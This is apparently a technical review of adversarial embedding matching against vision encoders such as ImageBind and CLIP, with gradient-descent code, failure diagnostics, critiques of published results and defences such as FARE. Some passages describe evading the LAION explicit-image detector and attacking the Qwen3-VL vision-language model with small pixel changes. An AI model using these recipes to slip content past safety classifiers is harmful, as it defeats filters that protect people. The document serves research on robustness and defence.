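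The singular values give direct evidence that J changes. Salman and colleagues plot them for a photograph of a parachute and for the same photograph after matching it to a tench, a kind of fish. The two spectra clearly differ, which the researchers attribute to the gradient descent used for matching. A linear encoder would have the same J, and so the same spectrum, everywhere. This too is only one example. Part of the difference could also come from the final scaling, which shrinks all the gains for whichever image has the longer h. Dividing each spectrum by its largest gain would remove that effect.

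A path can be nearly straight even when the spectrum of J changes along it, because the path tests J in only one of the 1,024 directions that the spectrum covers. In the toy encoder, moving from the origin to (1, 0, 0.5) changes the embedding by (3, 0.25), and J predicts (3, 0). The error is only 8%, but the smaller gain rises from 0.5 to 1.12. So someone who has moved an image to a new embedding should recompute J there, even if the first J predicted the move well.

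### Predicting errors under pixel noise

Random noise is a good practical test because we can use J to predict an error rate and compare it with experiment. Let w be the difference between the text embeddings of the current class and a rival, so that the class margin is w·f(x). To first order, independent Gaussian pixel noise ε with variance σ² changes the margin by w^T Jε = g·ε, where g = J^T w. This change is a sum of independent normal variables g_i·ε_i with variances σ²·g_i², so the margin is normal with mean w·f(x) and variance σ²·‖J^T w‖² = σ²·w^T JJ^T w, as stated earlier.

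The classifier makes an error when the margin falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−w·f(x)/(σ·‖J^T w‖)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

For a margin of 2 and ‖J^T w‖ = 4, noise with σ = 0.3 gives the margin a standard deviation of 1.2. Zero is then 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the predicted error rate is about 5%.

| σ | Standard deviation of the margin | Predicted error rate |
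|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.00003% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 16% |

With more than two classes, adding up the rates for each rival class overstates the total, because the sum counts a noisy image twice if two rival classes both score higher than the current class. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, avoid this double counting by modeling all the margins as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on the angles between the gradients g.

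They checked the formula against 10,000 noisy copies of each image, using several small image classifiers. It was accurate for weak noise and got less accurate as the noise grew. For models trained to have small gradients, it stayed accurate under stronger noise. For 50 images, the formula took 2 seconds on a GPU, while evaluating the noisy copies took 20 minutes.

Curvature matters more for noise than for a single step because the noise vector is very long. Its typical length is σ·√m, or 116 for ImageBind at σ = 0.3. Nearly all of it lies in the null space, where J predicts no effect. But if H is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, the noise shifts the average margin by about σ²/2 times the sum of H's diagonal entries. If those 150,528 entries average −0.0003, the shift is −2.0, enough to cancel the whole margin in the example. With that curvature, a step of length 1 along any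 one pixel would put the margin only 0.00015 away from the linear prediction, so measurements along single directions could easily miss the effect.

Han and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the margin and its gradient over a few noisy copies of x before applying the formula. Five copies are enough, and the result is more accurate than using J at x alone. In the toy encoder with the score 1 − z2 and σ = 1, the true error rate is about 35%, and averaging raises the predicted rate from 2% to 50%. The prediction is still about 15 points too high because a single square term dominates the toy encoder. In an image encoder, many small terms add up, and their total varies less around its average.

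The linear description can also be more accurate than these warnings suggest. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error to x is at distance −σ·Φ^(−1)(μ), where μ is the error rate at noise level σ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that this relation held approximately for most test images on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. In two cases they examined in detail, it predicted distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and a search found errors at 0.159 and 0.189, respectively. These results support a roughly flat boundary, but the models weren't vision transformers. The calculation also uses the measured error rate instead of J, so the results don't show that the Jacobian at x correctly locates the boundary.

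### The noise test on ImageBind

Salman and colleagues tested ImageBind on one unmodified photograph from each of the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They made 100 noisy copies of each photograph at every noise level. According to the paper's text, ImageBind classified every copy correctly up to σ = 0.3 and made mistakes above that, but one illustration shows a copy misclassified as a church at σ = 0.3. Images already matched to another class tolerate much less noise.

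The researchers regard this as agreement with the linear prediction, but it is only qualitative. They didn't compute the margins or ‖J^T w‖ for these photographs, so they have no predicted error rate to compare with the measured one. Almost any classifier makes more mistakes as noise increases, whether or not it is locally linear.

The error counts don't narrow down the ratio of the margin to ‖J^T w‖ much either. If a photograph has no errors in 100 copies, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With two classes, the linear formula is then consistent with any ratio of 0.56 or more. The worked example has a ratio of 0.5, which should produce about five errors in 100 copies.

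A quantitative version would take little extra work. For each photograph, nine reverse passes give J^T w for the nine rival classes, and the formula then gives a predicted error rate at each σ. The most useful noise levels have predicted rates between about 5% and 50%, where 1,000 copies can show a clear disagreement with the prediction. The margins are also worth recording, because a shift in their average reveals curvature before any classification changes, and even 100 copies give their standard deviation to within about 7%. J and the noise must use the same pixel scale, since σ = 0.3 on ImageBind's normalised pixels is only about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. Clipping noisy pixels to the 0-to-1 interval would make the noise non-Gaussian.

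## Moving an input to a chosen embedding by gradient descent

In embedding matching, the analyst picks a target, usually the embedding of another picture, and uses gradient descent to change the input until its embedding reaches the target or stops getting closer. Adding random noise to the input rarely moves its embedding far, and the analyst can't choose where it goes.

### The loss and the update

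Let t be the target embedding and e = f(x) − t the remaining error. Salman and colleagues minimise

L(x) = ½‖f(x) − t‖².

L is half the sum of the squared entries of e, so its derivative with respect to input number j is the sum over i of e_i·∂f_i/∂x_j, which is entry j of J^T e. The gradient is therefore J^T e, and one reverse pass computes it without the full Jacobian. Each step moves the input against the gradient,

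x ← x − η·J^T e,

where η is the learning rate.

J must be evaluated at the current x. Salman and colleagues write the gradient with J evaluated at the starting image x0, as an approximation, but code that differentiates the loss automatically uses the J for the current x at every step. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows the effect of keeping J fixed. They matched image representations inside CaffeNet, an early convolutional classifier, using either the real network or its linear approximation at the starting image. The approximation never brought the representation closer to the target than 80% of the original distance, while the real network reduced the distance to 50% or less at every layer they plotted, from the second convolution upward.

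Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, add a limit ε on the change to each pixel value and call the result projected representation matching, or PRM. After every step, PRM resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its starting value to the nearest allowed value. Their printed algorithm doesn't keep pixels between 0 and 1, so it is worth adding that limit too:

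```
lower, upper = (x0 - eps).clamp(min=0), (x0 + eps).clamp(max=1)
x = x0.clone()
for step in range(max_steps):
    x.requires_grad_(True)
    e = f(x) - target
    if e.norm() < tolerance:
        break
    g = torch.autograd.grad(0.5 * e.square().sum(), x)[0]
    x = (x - lr * g).detach()
    x = torch.minimum(torch.maximum(x, lower), upper)
```

The tolerance should depend on what the match is for. Suppose a linear classifier scores t's class above a rival class by a margin M, and w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Then any embedding within M/‖w‖ of t also scores higher for t's class than for that rival. Using the smallest such ratio over all rivals as the tolerance guarantees the same class. Without a tolerance like this, an embedding can be called "matched" while still far from its target. In the PRM experiments, the average cosine similarity between the final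 embedding and the target ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 across four datasets, which corresponds to angles of about 40 and 22 degrees.

### From feature inversion to embedding matching

The method grew out of attempts to see what a representation retains. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) started from random noise and used gradient descent to find an image whose representation matched a target. Their loss was the squared error divided by the target's squared length, plus penalties that kept pixel values in a normal range and neighbouring pixels similar. One code of 1,000 numbers gave several different reconstructions. They credit older work with inverting neural networks by backpropagation and cite Tatu and colleagues, who had shown that almost any two images can be altered to have nearly identical representations under SIFT, a hand-designed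 image descriptor.

*Hypersolid* (2026) uses feature inversion to reconstruct images from embeddings with a cosine loss, starting at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarging the image in stages to 224 by 224. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses fine noise.

Sabour and colleagues instead started from a real photograph, dropped the penalties, and usually allowed each colour value to change by at most 10 of its 255 levels. They used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients and keeps each pixel within its limit. At CaffeNet's second-to-last layer, the remaining distance averaged 32% of the original with a limit of 5 levels, 12% with 10 and 5% with 25. The averages were almost the same (34%, 12% and 5%) when they replaced the trained weights with random orthonormal ones, so matching is possible without training.

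Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, returned to plain gradient steps because L-BFGS takes a lot of computation. They used the same half-squared loss as Salman and colleagues and PRM, and rescaled each gradient so that the most affected pixel changed by exactly one level per step. They took their stopping thresholds from a face-recognition system set to wrongly accept one impostor in 1,000.

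### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose f is exactly linear. A step d changes e by Jd, and here d = −η·J^T e, so the new error is

e_new = (I − η·JJ^T)·e.

Since JJ^T multiplies each embedding direction u_i by its squared gain s_i², each step multiplies the part of the error along u_i by 1 − η·s_i². That part shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so for the error to shrink in every direction, η must stay below 2/s_1², where s_1 is the largest gain.

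The toy encoder f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²) shows the problem with this. Suppose gradient descent starts at the origin with target (0.3, 0.3) and η = 0.1. The gradient's x3 entry is 2·x3·e2, which is zero at x3 = 0, so x3 never moves, J never changes and the linear analysis is exact. Each step multiplies the error in the first output coordinate by 1 − 0.1·9 = 0.1 and the error in the second by 1 − 0.1·0.25 = 0.975.

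| Steps | e1 | e2 | ‖J^T e‖/‖e‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 | 2.15 |
| 1 | −0.030 | −0.293 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.285 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.233 | 0.50 |
| 182 | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0.50 |

The strong direction converges in two steps, while the error along the weak direction takes 182 steps to fall to 1%. The effective gain of the remaining error (last column) drops to the smaller gain almost immediately.

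Raising η doesn't help much, because the error in the strong direction grows once η exceeds 2/9, or about 0.222. The best single value, about 0.216, takes 83 steps to bring both errors below 1%. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, takes about 25 steps with η = 0.327 and a fraction of 0.51. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a fraction of 0.9 and cut the learning rate tenfold every few hundred steps.

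For a real encoder, power iteration gives the Jacobian's largest singular value, s1, and 1/s1² is a sensible first learning rate η. Since s1 changes along the path, the analyst should halve η whenever the loss rises.

### Is matching insensitive to the learning rate?

Salman and colleagues say their method is not sensitive to the learning rate and works from 0.001 to 0.09. Shams and colleagues make a similar claim for 0.001 to 0.9, and Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, repeat it for images matched to text embeddings. All three papers give the approximate number of iterations at two rates. When the learning rate η is small, the linear analysis predicts about 4.6/(η·s²) steps to remove 99% of the error along a direction, so a rate 90 times higher should need a ninetieth of the steps.

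| Encoder and target | Reported at 0.001 | Linear prediction at 0.09 | Reported at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, picture | 25,000 | 280 | 3,000 |
| ImageBind, text | 40,000 | 440 | 8,000 |
| MIL-VT (retinal images), picture | 8,000 | 90 | 1,500 |

The higher rate is faster in every case, but it takes 11 to 18 times as many steps as the linear analysis predicts. The most likely reason is that 0.09 is too large for the steepest directions along parts of the path, so the error in those directions oscillates instead of shrinking. *Unaligning Everything* reports high peaks in the loss during descent, which it attributes to nonlinearity. This explanation is a guess, because none of the papers reports s1 along the path and the iteration counts are rough.

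The papers show that descent finds a match at either learning rate, as it would for a linear encoder at any η below the limit. Salman and colleagues attribute this to the gradient being insensitive to the learning rate, but the gradient at a given x doesn't depend on η for any loss, so this can't be the explanation. A linear encoder would be stable at a rate of 0.9 only if s1 were below 1.5. PRM working at that rate is weaker evidence that s1 is this small than it seems, because clipping keeps the image bounded even when the rate is far too high.

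Learning rates don't carry over between programs either. If the loss averages over ImageBind's 1,024 embedding numbers, as PyTorch's mean-squared-error function does by default, the gradient is 512 times smaller than J^T e, and a rate of 0.09 has the effect of 0.00018. Moving the pixel normalisation inside or outside f changes the gains by a factor of about 3.7, and therefore the stability limit by a factor of about 14.

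### The match is not the nearest one

On the toy encoder, descent from the origin ends at (0.1, 0.6, 0), which is 0.61 away. If the encoder were linear, this would be the matching input nearest the origin. Every step would have the form J^T e with the same J, so the total change would have no component in the null space of J. Any other match would add such a component and so be farther from the origin.

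Curvature makes a shorter route possible. Any match has x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.6 − 2·x3², so its squared distance from the origin is

0.01 + (0.6 − 2·x3²)² + x3².

The distance from the origin is smallest at x3² = 0.175, where the input is (0.1, 0.25, 0.42) and the distance is 0.50. Near x3 = 0, the distance falls as x3 moves away from 0 in either direction, so descent has stopped at a local maximum of the distance along the curve of matches.

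Moving the starting point slightly, to (0, 0, 0.1), is enough to escape. The same descent then ends near (0.1, 0.33, 0.37), about 1% further from the origin than the nearest match. The gradient now has an x3 entry, and x3 grows as long as the second embedding number is below its target. On a real encoder, it makes sense to run descent from several slightly different starting points and keep the result with the smallest change. Even then, the length of the change is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest match, so the distances that papers report for their images may be larger than the minimum needed.

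### Gauss–Newton steps

Gradient descent is slow along weak directions because it multiplies the error by the gain, where it ought to divide. A Gauss–Newton step solves the linearised problem directly:

d = −J^T (JJ^T)^(-1) e.

This is the pseudo-inverse step, the shortest d for which Jd = −e. From the origin, it moves the toy encoder's input to (0.1, 0.6, 0) in one step instead of several hundred. From (0, 0, 0.1), the first step overshoots, making the second embedding number 0.34 instead of 0.30, and two more steps correct it. The resulting input is 0.54 from the origin, so this method doesn't find the nearest match either.

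For ImageBind, each step of the method needs the whole Jacobian, which takes 1,024 reverse passes, or about as much compute as 1,000 gradient steps. If three or four steps suffice, the method uses about as much compute as 3,000 iterations of gradient descent and much less than 25,000.

The step divides the error along each direction by that direction's gain, so small gains can make it too long. Removing an error of 0.01 along a direction with a gain of 0.001 takes a step of length 10, which may be far outside the range where J is useful. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces JJ^T with JJ^T + λI. A damped step removes only a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the error along a direction with gain s, so it removes almost none along the directions with the smallest gains. Embeddings of length 1 always need some damping, because one gain is exactly zero and JJ^T therefore has no inverse.

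Salman and colleagues mention quadratic and linear programming as ways to get optimal solutions. Minimising the straight-line length of d subject to Jd = −e is a quadratic program, which the pseudo-inverse solves. Minimising the largest pixel change under the same constraint is a linear program. Both solutions are optimal only for the linearised encoder, and the 80% result from CaffeNet suggests that solving such a problem once is not enough.

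### Cosine losses and other limits

If f(x) and t both have length 1, then ‖f(x) − t‖² = 2 − 2·f(x)·t, so the half-squared loss equals 1 minus the cosine similarity. The two losses are therefore equivalent for ImageBind's image embeddings, which have length 1. The choice matters for embeddings that aren't scaled to length 1, because a cosine loss ignores length, and a linear head with an offset b can put two embeddings that point the same way into different classes.

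Cosine losses are also convenient when the downstream model takes many vectors as input. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) attacks Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, using a loss that averages the cosine similarity between corresponding tokens across all four streams of visual input to the language model.

The limit on the change can take several forms, and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) states the problem for a general norm. A small limit on each pixel can still allow a large overall change. On an ImageBind-sized picture, moving every value by 4 levels out of 255 gives a change of Euclidean length 6.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

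Under a per-pixel limit, the step that reduces the loss fastest to first order moves every pixel by the full amount allowed, in the direction opposite the sign of its gradient. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) use such steps on the encoder of LeWorldModel, which plans a robot's actions by comparing embeddings of camera images. They start from a random point within the limit and take 100 steps, each a tenth of the limit. With a limit of 8 levels, this removes 82% to 97% of the squared distance to the target in four simulated environments, leaving 17% to 42% of the distance itself.

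*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* avoids clipping by writing the pixel change as ε·tanh(r) and optimising r without constraints, using Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each gradient entry. The change can never exceed ε, but pixels near the limit change slowly. At 99% of the limit, the derivative of tanh is 0.02, so the gradient for r is 50 times smaller than at zero. Adam's rescaling partly offsets this.

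### When matching fails

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss drops, then creeps, and ‖J^T e‖/‖e‖ settles at a low value | The remaining error lies in weak directions | Momentum or damped Gauss–Newton |
| The loss jumps up and down | η is above 2/s1² | Halve η |
| The loss is flat and many pixels are at their limit | Clipping | A looser limit |
| The gradient nearly vanishes while e is large and few pixels are at their limit | A stationary point | A different starting point |
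| The match disappears when the image is saved | Rounding | Final steps in whole pixel levels |
| The gradient is exactly zero or disagrees with finite differences | An operation inside f blocks derivatives | A differentiable version of f, or a search without gradients |

The gradient can be large even when clipping keeps pixels from moving. A pixel at its upper limit can't increase further, so the gradient's length should be computed only over pixels that are still free to move. Sabour and colleagues probably met this limit with some handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs, where they had to loosen it until traces of the target picture became visible.

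They also had trouble with a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. Matching its class scores was easy, but matching the second-last layer often ended far from the target. They suggest that fine-tuning had spoiled that layer as a general description of images. Very small gains would produce the same result, and checking the layer's singular values could have distinguished the two explanations.

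Rounding to 8 bits is harmless or fatal depending on the size of the change. If the original picture has whole levels, rounding erases every change smaller than half a level, but it also enlarges many of the others. Suppose the changes are normally distributed across pixels. The rounded change then consists of a multiple of the original change plus a remainder that acts much like random noise, which moves the embedding very little. The multiple is roughly the share of the first-order effect that survives:

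| Root-mean-square change, in levels | Share that survives rounding |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

Shams and colleagues report average image-quality scores that correspond to changes of about 1.9 levels for one set of retinal photographs and 0.4 for pictures of blood cells, so most of the effect should remain in both. A very sensitive encoder needs smaller changes, so its matches are most at risk.

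This is easy to guard against. Rozsa and colleagues apply each step to an unrounded copy of the image but test the match on the rounded version, so their procedure can't stop at a match that rounding would destroy. Bhosikar and colleagues finish with 20 steps of exactly one level each, which leaves a valid 8-bit image that needs no rounding.

Some encoders also round the values inside the network to save memory. The true derivative is then zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent needs an unrounded copy. An input that reaches the chosen embedding in the copy may not reach it in the rounded encoder. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that internal rounding removes small disturbances but enlarges bigger ones, and that disturbances tend to grow from layer to layer.

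A low final loss doesn't help if the target embedding is wrong. Bhosikar and colleagues wanted the embedding of a scene in which a simulated robot arm had moved. Their first renderer drew the floor pattern slightly out of place, which alone moved the embedding by a squared distance of 223, compared with 193 for the arm movement. Re-rendering the unchanged scene and comparing its embedding with the original's would catch this kind of mistake before descent begins.

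A random search can also move an image towards a target embedding when gradients are unavailable. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) starts from a white image, picks one colour value at random, gives it a random new value, and keeps the change only if the cosine similarity to the target rises. After 50,000 tries per target, the search had changed about 440 of the 150,528 values on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and about 920 on DINOv3. On OpenCLIP, the average similarity to a class's text embedding reached 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. This is still far below 1, so the images match their targets only in the sense that the right text ranks first.

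## What embedding matching has found and what follows from it

Researchers at Florida State University have applied embedding matching to everyday photographs, short texts and medical images, and concluded that the embeddings of vision transformers are not semantically meaningful. Their measurements mostly hold up, but the conclusion depends on a very demanding definition of "meaningful", and results from encoders trained to resist small changes contradict part of that conclusion.

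### Imagenette and "systematic accuracy"

Imagenette contains 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, such as parachutes, churches and golf balls. Salman and colleagues gave ImageBind the ten class names without training it further, and it classified all but 83 photographs correctly, an accuracy of 99.38%.

They then matched every photograph to each of the other nine classes by gradient descent, for a total of 120,546 matches. The target for each class was the embedding of the real photograph closest to the class average. The average itself could not be matched exactly, because every ImageBind image embedding has length 1 and the average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter.

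ImageBind assigned the altered photographs to their target classes, with a probability above 99.9% in the published Imagenette examples. A person would still put each photograph in its original class, so Salman and colleagues count every assignment as an error and give ImageBind a "systematic accuracy" of 0%.

They set no limit on how far a pixel could change, but they measured the changes over 1,000 random examples. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, higher for smaller changes) averaged 47 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 1.1 levels out of 255. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.982.

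ImageBind also fell to 0% on subsets of two other photograph collections, from 62.9% on MS-COCO and 68.88% on Open Images. Results for a second model, CLIPSeg, were less decisive. In the example shown, it ranked the target class first all nine times, but once with only 51%, against 46% for the original class.

### Images matched to texts

In the text-target study, Salman and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs to match the embeddings of 992 toxic comments, and they report 100% success. Of these comments, 68 had one token, 332 had two and 592 had three.

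A match counted as a success if ImageBind then chose the intended comment from the candidates, which is a weaker requirement than equal embeddings. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on OpenCLIP, the same random search ranked the right text first for 94.1% of ImageNet targets, but ranked the right image-based target first for only 27.8%.

The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.09 for one-token comments, 0.07 for two and 0.03 for three. If pixels run from 0 to 1, these are changes of about 23, 18 and 8 levels out of 255. The other reported sizes appear inconsistent. The total change averages between 0.47 and 0.98 in Euclidean length, but the researchers also count 4,500 pixels that changed by more than 0.03, including 795 by more than 0.05. Those pixels alone would give a length of at least 2.3. The counts may describe one unusually difficult image, so all of these sizes are best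 treated as rough.

### Medical images

Shams and colleagues fine-tuned MIL-VT, a transformer for retinal photographs, on APTOS2019, which has five grades of diabetic eye disease, and RFMiD2020, which has 1,900 photographs labelled normal or diseased. They matched each photograph in a random part of the test set to one with a different label. MIL-VT computes one embedding from its class token and another from its patches, and they tried both. They also tested MedViT-L, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, on small pictures of blood cells and skin.

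The match rate is the share of altered images that the classifier gives the target's true label.

| Dataset and model | Embedding | Pixel limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019, MIL-VT | patches | 0.02 | 81.3% | 5.0% | 73.9% |
| APTOS2019, MIL-VT | patches | 0.10 | 81.3% | 5.0% | 74.4% |
| APTOS2019, MIL-VT | class token | 0.02 | 81.3% | 6.0% | 76.4% |
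| APTOS2019, MIL-VT | class token | 0.10 | 81.3% | 5.5% | 75.4% |
| RFMiD2020, MIL-VT | patches | 0.02 | 87.2% | 27.0% | 73.0% |
| RFMiD2020, MIL-VT | patches | 0.10 | 87.2% | 27.0% | 73.0% |
| RFMiD2020, MIL-VT | class token | 0.02 | 87.2% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| RFMiD2020, MIL-VT | class token | 0.10 | 87.2% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| bloodMNIST, MedViT-L | – | 0.10 | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% |
| dermaMNIST, MedViT-L | – | 0.10 | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% |

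Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.10 made almost no difference. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 200 images, so the results at the two limits differ by only one or two images. Descent probably seldom needed the extra room, since a limit of 0.02 allows a change of 5 levels and the typical change on APTOS2019 was about 1.9 levels. Limits of one or two levels would have been more informative.

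Even perfect matching would leave accuracy on RFMiD2020 at about 13%, because MIL-VT mislabels about that share of the unaltered photographs. With only two classes, an image that exactly matches a mislabelled target gets its own correct label. The observed accuracy is 26% to 27%. Shams and colleagues attribute most of the failed matches to classifier errors, but incomplete matching probably accounts for about half of them, since the final embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77 to their targets.

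In the MedViT rows, accuracy and match rate add up to 103.3% for blood cells and 125% for skin. They can't add up to more than 100%, because every target has a different label from the original and so no image can count towards both. At least one of the columns must measure something other than its stated definition, and the skin result in particular is hard to use.

The similarity scores come from 1,000 examples per dataset.

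| Dataset | Altered image and original | Altered image and target |
|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | 42.6 dB, SSIM 0.972 | 28.7 dB, SSIM 0.764 |
| RFMiD2020 | 43.5 dB, SSIM 0.982 | 27.5 dB, SSIM 0.742 |
| bloodMNIST | 55.5 dB, SSIM 0.997 | 12.7 dB, SSIM 0.401 |
| dermaMNIST | 53.1 dB, SSIM 0.995 | 14.5 dB, SSIM 0.553 |

### The argument about semantic meaning

Shams and colleagues say that a meaningful representation should be stable (similar conditions get similar embeddings) and distinctive (different conditions get distinguishable ones). Their argument, and that of Salman and colleagues, can be set out like this:

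1. Close to an ordinary image there is another that looks the same to people but has nearly the embedding of an image from a different class.
2. Images that look the same to people have the same meaning.
3. A semantically meaningful embedding gives similar vectors to all inputs with the same meaning, and different vectors to all inputs with different meanings.
4. So these embeddings are not semantically meaningful.

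The evidence for the first premise is good for the encoders tested. Its weakest part is the claim that the images look the same to people, which rests on similarity scores and the researchers' own inspection. None of the three studies reports a test with human observers, and a test on retinal photographs would need clinicians. Still, a change of one or two levels is hard to see in most photographs. The second premise is also hard to dispute for a picture of a parachute.

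The conclusion follows because the third premise includes the word "all", but that word makes "meaningful" require correct behaviour on the worst input anyone can find. If the premise were only about typical inputs, ImageBind's 99.38% would be strong evidence that its embeddings carry meaning.

The study used gradient descent to find altered photographs that ImageBind misclassifies, so the 0% figure doesn't estimate how often ImageBind fails on photographs that people take. By contrast, ImageBind correctly classified nearly all of the study's copies of ten photographs with random noise added, even when the noise was at least 18 times as large as the typical matching change.

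The figure also means little without the size of the changes. With no limit, descent could in principle turn an image of a parachute into a recognisable tench, and an encoder that then classified it as a tench would be right. The result matters because changes of about one level per pixel were enough. A more standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a stated limit.

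Gupta and colleagues draw a more moderate conclusion from evidence that is in some ways more striking. They made nearly blank images, each with a few hundred coloured dots on white, and the intended target ranked first among 1,000 for 94.1% of class texts on OpenCLIP and 85.8% of class averages on DINOv3. The same number of dots with random positions and colours succeeded 0.1% of the time, so the dots had to be chosen for the target. The researchers still regard embedding similarity as a useful guide to meaning on natural images, and conclude only that high similarity doesn't guarantee that an image visibly contains the target. Their conclusion fits the matching results better than the claim that the embeddings have no meaning.

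### Collisions that every encoder has

Shams and colleagues also argue that the weakness comes from the mapping between inputs and representations, and so affects every model with a similar structure. This is partly true, because no continuous function from m numbers to fewer than m can give every input a different output. Some collisions are therefore unavoidable, just as a null space is. But the dimensions don't determine which inputs collide, or how close a colliding input is to a given photograph.

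The gains limit how closely a small change to an image can match a target embedding. If a change of length a moves the embedding by a distance D, the gain must be at least D/a somewhere on the straight line between the two images. At 47 dB, an ImageBind-sized change has a length of about 1.7. If the embeddings of a parachute and a tench were 60 degrees apart, D would be 1 and the gain would have to reach at least 0.58 somewhere on that line. If no gain along the line exceeded 0.1, the change would need a length of at least 10, or about 6.6 levels per pixel. Whether there is an invisible path from a parachute to a tench therefore depends on the size of the gains, which training can alter.

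### Whether a match survives being saved

Rounding to whole pixel levels should erase little of the effect of these changes, even for the blood-cell pictures. JPEG compression is more likely to erase it, because it often alters a photograph by more than one or two levels and discards fine detail first. None of the three matching studies reports testing this. Gupta and colleagues tested 64 of their nearly blank images in each setting. JPEG at quality 75 cut top-rank success from 93.8% to 14.1% for class texts on OpenCLIP, and from 82.8% to zero on DINOv3. Cropping the images to their central 90% cut success to 4.7% in both cases. Compression tends to remove isolated dots like those in these images, so the JPEG results may not apply to matched photographs. They are still a good reason to save, reload and re-embed an image before claiming that it would fool a working system. An attacker who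 knows the file format could also include the compression in f and search for changes that survive it.

### The researchers' replies

Salman and colleagues anticipate the objection that their results conflict with excellent benchmark scores. They reply that even the largest dataset covers the input space very sparsely, so benchmarks can't predict behaviour across the whole space.

A random sample gives a reliable error rate for the population it comes from, even if it covers the input space sparsely and the inputs have many dimensions. With 13,394 photographs, the standard error of the 99.38% figure is about 0.07 percentage points. But the sample doesn't show how the encoder will do on inputs from another source, or on inputs chosen to cause errors. Sparse coverage is a real problem in those cases, which matter for any system that accepts images from strangers.

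Their other reply is that a matched image is worse than an ordinary adversarial example, which targets one classifier, because it misleads every component that builds on the embedding. This is true for an exact match, since equal embeddings give equal outputs. But the published matches are approximate, and a component that makes fine distinctions could still tell the two embeddings apart.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this on the LAION detector, which helped to filter a large public image collection. The detector is a small classifier on top of CLIP embeddings, and it recognises 99.6% of sexually explicit images. The researchers changed each pixel of such images by at most 8 levels to move their embeddings towards those of harmless images, without using the classifier. Detection fell to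 28.2%. It fell to zero when they attacked the encoder and classifier together. These results largely support the reply, although the classifier still detected some of the images when the attack did not target it.

### Encoders trained to resist matching

Shams and colleagues say that conventional robustness training is generally insufficient, and cite a finding that adjusting only the final linear layer doesn't help. This is expected, because a new final layer can't separate embeddings that are already equal. The finding doesn't show what happens when training changes the encoder itself, a question Salman and colleagues left open in the text-target study.

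Croce and colleagues provide most of an answer. They fine-tuned CLIP and DINO encoders on ImageNet, mainly with a method called FARE, which minimises

max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f_orig(x)‖².

f_orig is the original encoder with its weights frozen, and δ may change each pixel by at most 4 levels. For each training image, the method searches for the δ that moves the embedding furthest from the original one, then adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. It needs no labels, and it keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones.

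The researchers then ran a form of embedding matching with a limit of 8 levels, twice the limit used in training. Over 200 steps, they moved each test image towards 16 images of the opposite kind, explicit or harmless. They then gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images, some of which belonged to an intermediate class. The table shows the share of test images labelled correctly.

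| Encoder | Explicit, before | Explicit, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| The same with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| CLIP, transformer | 92.6% | 4.0% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| The same with FARE | 94.8% | 74.4% | 85.2% | 54.4% |
| DINO, transformer | 86.8% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 4.8% |
| The same with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

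Within each pair, the architecture and the numbers of inputs and outputs are the same, so the null space has the same guaranteed size. Only the weights differ, so the ease of matching at 8 levels is mostly a product of training. It also isn't specific to transformers, since the ordinary convolutional encoder did just as badly.

FARE's robust encoders also put unaltered images in roughly the same places as before, so whatever meaning that arrangement had is still there, but their embeddings move less when the pixels change. The argument about meaning treats the arrangement of embeddings and their sensitivity to pixel changes as one property. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) supports the drop in sensitivity with a simpler measurement, showing that CLIP encoders respond much less to random noise added to clean images after adversarial fine-tuning.

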